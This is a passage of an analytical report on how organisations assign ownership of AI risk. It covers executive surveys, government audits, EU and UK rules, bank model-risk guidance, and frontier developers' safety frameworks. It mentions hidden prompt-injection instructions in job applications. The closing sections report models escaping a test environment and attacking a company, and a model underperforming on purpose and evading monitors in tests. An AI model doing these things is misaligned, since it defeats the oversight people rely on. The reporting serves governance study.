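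The gap is smaller than it looks, because the directors' answer combines the top executives with the level below, and 54% of executives chose one of the two. Some heads of finance or law are also top executives. The survey was small, and it asked about leading AI rather than about its risks. But Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer gave a plausible reason for the remaining difference. He said executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved in it, while boards that hear this conclude that nobody is in charge.

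In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of executives surveyed reported that their organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

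When IBM asked the same executives who was responsible for harm caused by AI agents, the most common answer was the CIO or CTO, chosen by only 17%. The two results are compatible, because a board can oversee AI risk without anyone below it being responsible for switching off a faulty agent. Four in five of the executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their policy as a result.

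Small differences in wording explain other contradictions. *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, from the security software company Splunk, reports that 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management. In the IANS survey, the CISO was the primary owner at no more than 26% of companies. Splunk's survey dates from July and August 2025, according to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026). The two figures could both be right, because a CISO who checks every new AI tool for security holes is responsible for part of the governance, even if the CIO has the last word.

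Surveys differ on the role chief executives play in AI. According to Rework, a survey by the consultancy BCG found that 72% of chief executives are now the main decision-makers on AI. In 2025 research by the British standards body BSI, only 31% said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. The BSI question covered both decisions and risk, and deciding to buy an AI system is more attractive than answering for its mistakes.

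Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Most of the AI leaders IBM surveyed thought decision rights were clear, but in IBM's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, a broader study of 1,000 top executives, seven in ten reported unclear decision rights and accountability. People who run AI programmes probably know the rules better than their colleagues, but they may also be more inclined to think the rules work.

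None of these surveys can show which owner makes a company safer. Lagonsin's *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (2026) describes an IANS survey of 113 CISOs in which those who reported clear ownership of AI governance were more confident about managing AI risk over the next two years, but their confidence may be misplaced. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) concludes that there is little evidence that any one arrangement is best at preventing failures. BSI also found that companies tend to assign AI to whoever is already powerful, such as a strong CIO or an influential data team. This is how a risk ends up with the wrong owner, although a powerful owner at least has some authority.

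### Chief AI officers in the US government

Unlike companies, federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers. In March 2024 OMB, which had pressed agencies to prepare for Y2K, issued a memorandum giving them 60 days to do so. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the post and a list of minimum safeguards for the most consequential uses of AI, such as testing a system before relying on it.

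Under both memoranda, an agency that cannot meet the safeguards for such a use must stop it unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. Granting a waiver is a form of risk acceptance, so the officer owns at least part of the risk. But the officer must also promote AI, and in 2025 the White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". This may make it awkward for them to refuse a waiver.

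Auditors have found that appointing an AI officer was easier than setting up controls. The clearest case is the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose inspector general reported on 12 May 2026. The department had a chief AI officer but had not updated its policies or put the minimum safeguards in place for its riskiest systems (Government Executive, 2026). Of the 82 AI uses the auditors identified, 73 lacked the formal approval that federal computer systems need before they operate, according to ExecutiveGov. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) addressed its report to the deputy chief information officer, and the chief information officer's office agreed to all four recommendations.

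Other audits found different gaps:

- At the Small Business Administration, the CIO is also the chief AI officer, and the CIO's post changed hands several times in early 2025. The agency published its first public list of AI uses in March 2026, two months late and more than three years after Congress required such lists, as FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* recounts.
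- At the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI, but GAO found that none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight. Its inspector general thought this created risks to patients and made errors hard to monitor, FedScoop reported.
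- The Department of Homeland Security had appointed an officer and made progress on oversight, but had no formal plan for carrying out its AI strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

Auditors look for faults, and none of these audits compared agencies with and without a chief AI officer. The officers also had a difficult start, as the rules changed after a year and GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups in July 2025. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before. Lists of these uses could put pressure on agencies, as OMB's quarterly Y2K reports did, but only if agencies publish the lists on time.

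### The EU's duty to assign human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. It does not require a chief AI officer. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

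A company that uses a program to rank job applicants might choose an experienced recruiter to oversee it. The company would have to make sure that the recruiter understood the program's limits, knew that people tend to trust a computer's ranking too readily, and could overrule the program's ranking. If the company had reason to think that the program was putting people's rights at risk, for example by marking down older applicants, it would have to stop using the program and tell the supplier and the authorities.

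This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment program, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards. A broader duty to promote AI literacy among staff has applied since February 2025.

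The Act only partly meets the definition of a risk owner, because the recruiter must have authority but the fine for a breach falls on the company, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to each system separately. A company with 30 high-risk systems could appoint 30 competent overseers without anyone noticing that several of the systems made the same mistake, much as the banks' trading and mortgage departments could each report their own losses correctly. Many ordinary uses fall outside the duty because it covers only high-risk systems, and a chatbot that misquotes an airline's fares would not normally count as one.

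### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain already makes named bank executives personally answerable, under rules that were not written with AI in mind. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, excuses close to those Thompson describes in large organisations. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

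The regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. Each of a bank's activities, business areas and management functions must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, and the bank must keep a map showing who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

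In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former CIO, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the regime for not doing enough to make sure that TSB managed its supplier properly. A bank that buys an AI system from an outside developer is in a similar position, and its senior managers would find it hard to argue that the developer was solely to blame.

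In 2022 the regulators asked for views on creating a separate senior manager for AI, and most of those who replied thought the existing posts were enough. The regulators think that whoever is responsible for an activity is already responsible for the bank's use of AI in it. The head of lending would be responsible for an AI lending program, for example, while the chief operations officer usually answers for technology and the chief risk officer for the overall control of risk. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, confirmed that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime.

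The approach makes it hard for a bank to leave an AI system without an owner, but several managers can still share responsibility for one. In a survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA found that 84% of the financial firms surveyed had an accountable person for their approach to AI, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies. 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

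That makes "reasonable steps" hard to define. A head of lending can be expected to ask how often a program wrongly rejects applicants, but perhaps not to find a fault that its developer missed. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what would happen. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

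## Which department is suited to own AI risk?

An organisation choosing an owner for AI risk can ask which harms each department's staff have learned to notice, which they tend to miss, what they can stop, and whether they would be judging their own work. Surveys are less useful because they cannot show which executive would make the best owner. A tool that screens job applicants is a good test case because its possible failures fall within the expertise of several professions.

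Imagine that a retailer receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs as shop managers. It buys a tool that reads each application and gives it a score, and its recruiters interview the 200 people with the highest scores. Several things could go wrong:

- The tool could be biased. Suppose that 2,400 of the applicants are men and 1,600 are women, and that the recruiters interview 150 men and 50 women. About 6% of the men got an interview but only 3% of the women. The gap does not prove that the tool is unfair, but somebody should find out what caused it.
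- Applicants' data could leak, either from the retailer or from the supplier.
- Outsiders could manipulate the tool. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the tool to give a top score.
- The tool could reject good applicants of every kind, for example because it misreads unusual job titles. If men and women suffer equally, a test for bias will not find the fault.
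- The supplier could fail. It might go bankrupt, have a breakdown in the busiest week, or change how the tool works without telling its customers.

The table shows how many of these problems each department would probably notice if it were the only owner. The entries are judgements about typical staff, so a CISO who once worked in statistics would notice more than the table suggests.

| Sole owner | Bias | Data leaks | Manipulation | Wrong rejections | Supplier failure |
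|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| IT | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Legal | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Model risk team (banks) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Chief AI officer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The head of recruitment is not in the table but would own the risk under the three lines model, because recruiters decide whom to interview. Recruiters know what a good applicant looks like, but most know little about testing software, and the tool saves them weeks of reading.

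### Security and IT

Security staff look for attackers. With an AI tool that scores job applications, they would ask how the supplier stores the applications, and they might submit one with a hidden instruction to see whether its score rose. They would probably miss bias and wrong rejections, because these can occur while the tool runs normally. A chief information security officer (CISO) can often block software from the company's network or refuse to connect it to applicants' data. The CISO would seldom be judging their own work, since another department usually chooses the tool.

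IT staff know how the tool connects to other systems and what to do when it breaks down. They also have the most practical power, because they can switch it off. But they are no better than security staff at noticing unfair scores, and may not consult the people who are better at it. In a Deloitte survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, only 11% named legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to achieving their objectives.

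IT also often chooses the software. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) found that 42% of the organisations it surveyed let the CIO or head of IT decide which AI to buy and adopt. Another 16% left the decision to a chief data or AI officer, and 10% to the chief executive. In most of these organisations, the buyer is also responsible for any legal breach, security hole or harm to customers that the tool causes. Schellman calls this a single point of failure, because buyers have a reason to rate their own purchases as low-risk and nobody else is in a position to object.

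A risk owner is supposed to have both authority and accountability, so this arrangement is not wrong in itself. A CIO who must answer for the hiring tool has a good reason to choose it carefully. Once the tool is running, though, the same CIO has a reason to play down complaints, so somebody else needs to hear them, and boards often do not. Schellman found that 54% of organisations regularly report to the board on AI governance, and 36% of boards regularly discuss AI from outside suppliers. Schellman sells audits, so it profits when companies decide they need an outside check.

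Buyers may also have less control than they think, because suppliers are adding AI to products that companies already use, including the systems that store job applications. Even if the retailer never buys a screening tool, its recruitment software could start scoring applicants after an update. Nobody would have assessed the risk, because there would have been no purchase to prompt an assessment. The retailer could still be held responsible for the results, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

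### Privacy officers and conflicts of interest

Privacy staff would ask whether the tool needs all the information it collects, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether a rejected applicant can request a human review. They would see part of the bias problem, but they could also make it harder to test for bias, because testing requires knowing applicants' sex, age or ethnicity, and privacy staff usually try to collect less of that information.

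EU law also limits which risks some privacy officers may own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO advises on data protection law, monitors whether the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator. Managers may not tell DPOs how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it, and DPOs report directly to the highest level of management. DPOs may have other duties if these do not create a conflict of interests.

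In February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data protection officer (DPO) has a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why or how the organisation uses personal data. National courts must judge this from the facts of each case. The ruling concerned X-FAB Dresden, a German company whose DPO also chaired the council that represented its employees. In 2020, the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its DPO was also its head of compliance, risk management and audit, and so ran departments whose use of data the DPO was supposed to check.

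The owner of the hiring tool has to decide whether to use it, which information to give it and when to stop. These are decisions about why and how the retailer uses applicants' data, so a DPO who made them would have a conflict of interest. The DPO could still keep a list of the company's AI tools, advise on their risks and take objections to the board. If the retailer wants its privacy team to own AI risk, it could appoint a separate chief privacy officer to make the decisions and have the DPO check them. If it just adds AI to the DPO's duties, the DPO will either be unable to make these decisions or lose their independence by making them.

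### Legal departments

Lawyers know discrimination law, so they would take the gap between men's and women's interview rates seriously. They can also write a contract that makes the supplier report leaks and give notice of changes. They are less likely to worry about harms that are legal. A company can usually reject an excellent applicant by mistake without breaking any law, as long as the mistake is unrelated to the person's sex, age or another protected characteristic.

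A legal department can often hold up a contract for an AI tool, but once the tool is in use, the department normally advises and another manager decides. It seldom has to judge its own work, although it might be reluctant to criticise a contract it had approved. Lawyers' duty to protect the company is a more serious problem. A written test showing that a hiring tool favours men would help the company fix it, but would also help a rejected woman who sued. A cautious lawyer may therefore discourage the test. After the SolarWinds lawsuit, some people in the security industry had a similar fear about written records of weaknesses.

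### How banks check their models

Banks have a well-developed method for checking programs that help to make decisions. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published joint guidance on "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. They defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will not repay. Even a sound model can do harm if a bank uses it for the wrong job. For instance, a tool built to score office workers might be useless for choosing shop managers.

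Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) and OCC (2011) describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. The bank keeps an inventory of all the models it is using, developing or has recently retired.
2. The developers write down what the model is for and test it, including with extreme data.
3. Before the bank relies on the model, other people validate it. They should not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Purchased models need validation too.
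4. If the validators find serious faults, the bank bans the model or limits its use until somebody fixes them. If nobody can, the bank rejects it.
5. The bank goes on comparing the model's predictions with what happens, records how often staff overrule it, and reviews each model at least once a year.

Internal auditors then check whether the whole process works. The regulators called the principle behind this process "effective challenge", which depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. These resemble the independence, knowledge and authority that the owner of a misplaced risk lacks.

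The OCC explained in 2011 why a bank could not leave the job of challenging a model to the people who used it. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own pay or performance. The retailer's recruiters would be in the same position, because they save time if the tool works quickly and never meet the applicants it rejects.

A validator could measure wrong rejections by asking experienced recruiters to read some of the rejected applications without knowing the scores. If the recruiters read a random 200 of the 3,800 applications the tool rejected and would have interviewed ten of those applicants, the tool probably missed about 190 suitable people. The estimate is rough because recruiters make mistakes too, but without this test the retailer might not know there was a problem.

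A model risk team would be the best of the six at judging the scores. It is weaker on hidden instructions and data leaks, and few companies outside finance have one. It also does not normally own the risk, because the department that uses a model is responsible for the model's results. If the team owned the risk, it would have a stake in whether the model passed.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

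On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter version. They kept the principle of effective challenge, described an inventory as common practice and still expected banks to validate suppliers' models. Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) changed several other things:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Quantitative methods of most kinds | Complex quantitative methods, excluding generative AI and AI agents |
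| Harm to the bank | Financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Use before validation | Where validation was not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also when the business need is urgent |
| Supervision | Examiners could use it to assess banks | No criticism of a bank simply for not following it |

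The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They said they left out generative AI, which produces text or other material, and AI agents because both were new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a plan to ask the public about banks' use of both.

Suppose a bank uses the hiring tool. The model risk team has guidance to work from if the tool calculates scores with ordinary statistics. The guidance doesn't cover a chatbot-style model that reads and ranks the applications, even though such a model may be harder to test. The definition of harm also matters, because a wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant and costs the bank little unless somebody sues. The team could therefore reasonably put the tool near the bottom of its list.

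The agencies still want banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Stanley (2026) made the same point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* noted that the 2011 guidance had assigned named owners to each model, and it asked who would be accountable if an AI agent began to discriminate.

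The OCC gave a partial answer on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework to help examiners assess AI. The framework, which calls AI "super intelligence" following a recent executive order, applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI mostly adds to a bank's existing risks, such as bad loans or breaches of the law (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's leaders may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, but the framework sets no enforceable requirement to do so.

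If the owners of existing risks also own AI, no single department may see the combined risk. A bank might use the same supplier's AI to screen applicants, detect fraud and answer customers, and one fault could damage all three. Banks created CROs to add up risks of this kind. The April guidance advised banks to look at the combined risk from models that share data or methods, but in the November framework the OCC made clear that it was not asking banks to add up their AI risks.

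Britain has kept a named person in charge of model risk. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for the whole system for managing model risk. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers AI techniques and models from outside suppliers. Under the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, the board should appoint this person and decide how much model risk the bank will accept. The senior manager is responsible for how well the bank checks its models, but the head of lending, for example, remains responsible for the loans.

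### Chief AI officers

A chief AI officer should know something about all five harms, and might know that hidden instructions can fool a screening tool even if the head of recruitment has never heard of them. But the officer's general understanding of bias can't replace a lawyer who knows the law or a statistician who can measure the gap. The officer therefore has to borrow staff from other departments, and may have no power to make those departments lend them.

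If an officer who must both promote AI and answer for its risks has promised the board that a hiring tool will halve recruitment costs, they will find it hard to judge complaints about the tool fairly. Splitting the two jobs would help, but companies may see that as paying twice for the same expertise. BSI, a standards body that publishes an AI standard companies can be audited against, concluded in *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026) that power, resources and reach across departments matter more than job title.

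### Blame without authority

Security and IT chiefs complain that they are blamed for AI failures they could not have prevented. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warned that this could happen to CISOs because AI risk has no clear owner. Hale's *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business* (2026) reported that companies were already holding CIOs accountable when AI went wrong.

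This could easily happen with the hiring tool. The CISO reviews the supplier's security and approves it. Six months later, rejected applicants complain of bias, and the only approval on file is the CISO's. That approval covered only security, but a board looking for somebody to blame may treat it as covering bias too.

There is less evidence of how often this happens. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found that studies variously pointed to the CTO, the supplier, the board and others. The most relevant evidence is IBM's survey of technology executives, many of whom said they answered for AI they did not fully control. They were describing their own jobs, so they may have understated their control. Still, in the companies where Hinton reported that AI governance had no owner, it is easier to blame whoever last handled the system.

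Some executives want legal protection, which is understandable after the cases against the security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds. Erwin (2026), in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, argues that companies should instead match responsibility and authority across all the teams that manage a risk. Erwin is the CISO of Fastly, an internet services company, so he has a personal interest, but he is not asking for less responsibility. With the power to stop the hiring tool, a CISO might prevent a failure instead of needing legal protection afterwards.

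### One executive or shared ownership?

Ryan Whelan, who leads Accenture's work on cyber threats, argues that every company needs one executive who is answerable for AI risk and has the board's full support. He told Alspach (2026), in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, that most companies discuss the business case for AI first and its security later. This executive would make sure that the board heard about both at the same time. The role could go to the CISO, depending on the company.

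Whelan also said that companies resist the idea because the executive would have to tell colleagues to slow down, which is an "uphill battle". He suggested that the executive should work with people who already handle risk, such as the general counsel and the CRO. Accenture sells security and AI services, and a new executive would be a likely customer.

A single executive in charge of AI risk could notice when several departments depend on the same supplier, and nobody could claim that AI was somebody else's job. But one person cannot know enough about hiring, lending and customer service to decide how much risk to accept in each. A large company may have hundreds of AI tools, and the executive could end up approving them all without understanding any.

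Deloitte argues for shared ownership. It proposes giving each important use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and someone to oversee the risk. The company would also write down who can approve the tool, who can pause it, whom to consult and whom to inform. This brings in people who can see different harms, but three owners could blame each other, as GM's engineers and committees did. Deloitte accepts that one person should be accountable for the outcome. It also sells advice on AI governance, and companies need more of that advice when a scheme has more roles.

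The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whelan wants other risk leaders involved, Deloitte wants one accountable owner for each use, and Schellman recommends a single accountable executive who takes advice from other departments. They mainly disagree about whether a company needs one owner for all its AI or one for each use. It could have both. The owner of each use would know the work, and the executive would keep the company's inventory, watch for shared suppliers and settle disputes.

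For the hiring tool, the retailer could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Whose advice comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for a particular job | Head of recruitment | Security, privacy, legal and IT |
| Judge whether the scores are accurate and fair | A reviewer from outside recruitment and IT | Experienced recruiters and lawyers |
| Pause the tool | Head of recruitment, CISO or AI executive, acting alone | Nobody's |
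| Start it again | AI executive | The reviewer and the head of recruitment |

The head of recruitment would own the risk, but could not restart the tool just because 50 jobs were still unfilled. The CISO could stop an attack without first having to debate the effect on recruitment. The reviewer could be someone from another department or an outside firm, as long as their pay did not depend on the tool's success.

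The power to pause could also make people too cautious. A CISO has little to lose by stopping the tool at the first sign of trouble, because the CISO does not have to read 4,000 applications by hand. The Air Force generals who would accept no Y2K risk had a similar incentive. The retailer could end a pause after two days unless the AI executive extends it, so that somebody with a wider view has to decide. But that only works if the executive can be reached over a weekend and has staff who can look at the evidence.

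## Who is responsible for risk in the companies that build frontier AI?

A retailer that buys a hiring tool mostly risks harming its own applicants, but a very capable AI model could harm people with no connection to the company that built it. For example, criminals might attack a hospital's network using a model that is good at finding security flaws. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, therefore need someone who can decide that a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training.

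Many companies that build frontier AI have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies and limits severe risks from its most capable models and who makes those decisions. Under most of these frameworks, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds it set earlier, and adds safeguards if the model crosses one. The person who then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable is the closest thing the company has to a risk owner.

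### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. It published the first version in September 2023 and the eighth in May 2026, according to its list of changes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries it out. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, technical staff tested each model and reported on its abilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether Anthropic could release it, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not own Anthropic stock.

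On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more power than most chief risk officers, who have no veto over individual loans. The role's weakness was its lack of independence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He knew the models as well as anyone, but he was judging the work of the research organisation he helped to lead.

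Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 requires it to publish Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all its deployed models together, which resembles the adding-up that banks created CROs to do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a competitor already sells a model that helps attackers just as much, a new one may add little, even though the total danger is high.

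Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. An outside review that the Trust can request is a stronger check than one that managers can decline to commission, although the Trust has to suspect a problem before it requests a review.

### OpenAI

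OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could open up a new route, and also needs safeguards during development.

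The framework divides the decision among several people:

- Technical staff test the model and its safeguards, and write reports on both.
- The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
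- The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI is unusually clear that its chief executive accepts the risk of a release and is therefore the risk owner. This makes it hard for a release to go ahead without anyone answering for it. But the chief executive also answers for OpenAI's growth, and appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, after which leaders can replace anyone whose advice they dislike. At the largest US national banks, by contrast, the board or its risk committee must approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer.

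OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The group can therefore advise but not veto. It must try to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, so a member who wanted a long delay would have to argue for it.

OpenAI also has a provision on competitors, which allows it to lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The decision would apparently go to the chief executive as usual, whereas Anthropic's policy sends such decisions to the board and the Trust. Outside approval probably matters most here, because a chief executive who is losing customers to a rival has a strong reason to conclude that the rival has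 already created the risk.

The board is the main check on the chief executive. OpenAI (2025), an update for that year's AI summit in Paris, described the company's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee can do this only if it learns of a concern before the release, and the framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to report every disagreement to it.

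In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded, at the end of July, the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

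In both accounts, different people lead different subjects. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI says Jain does. Splitting the work could put each risk closer to the people who understand it, as long as Jain has the time and staff to look for dangers that fall between subjects.

### Other developers

The table summarises the frameworks that four other companies published in 2025. Some have since revised theirs, including Google in September of that year.

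| Developer and date | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can check or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February | Its own evaluation staff | Company councils approve a plan when a model reaches a warning threshold | Its AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the framework is working |
| Microsoft, February | Staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board, under the company's ordinary rules |
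| Meta, February | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | No one named |
| xAI, August | Planned to name a risk owner for each main area, such as cyberattacks | No one named | No one named |

Microsoft could rely on its existing audit department and board procedures, while younger companies have to build theirs. Google DeepMind relies on councils, and more than one may approve a plan, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. xAI came closest to using the term "risk owner" in the sense of the standard, but its risk owners would only be advisers if they had no authority to hold back a model.

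The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model as usual, needs stronger safeguards for a yellow one, and should suspend the development or release of a red one. The framework is a template for developers in general, so it is weak evidence of who makes these decisions inside any one Chinese company.

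### One release at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The release shows how the framework worked in public:

1. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including Astra's, for two weeks.
2. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this view the night before, and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules.
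3. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later.
4. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
5. On 3 September the company released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to offer it to paying users over the following days, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explained. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

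Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence, and the chief executive or a designate should have made the decision. OpenAI's announcements mention neither and use "we" throughout. They describe the tests in considerable detail, but an outsider cannot tell from them who accepted the risk or whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed, which is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

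Updates to the framework also lagged behind model development. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, the company still described the update as future work. In late September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was still developing a framework for these documents.

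OpenAI assigned responsibility more precisely for emergencies during training. Automated monitors watch models that use tools, and page the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have broken an important security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Three teams sharing a duty might each wait for the others to act, but pausing by default reduces that danger, much as it did for the biosafety committees.

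The arrangement depends on the monitors noticing the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which staff pushed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. That gives whoever accepts the risk a reason to worry less, but Astra's ability to evade monitoring makes it harder to be sure.

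### The same decision at Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar problem of uncertain evidence with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the final judgement. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

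When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it treated the model as if it might be. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold and used the extra report to address its doubts. When the evidence is unclear, the rule about who must prove what can matter as much as who decides.

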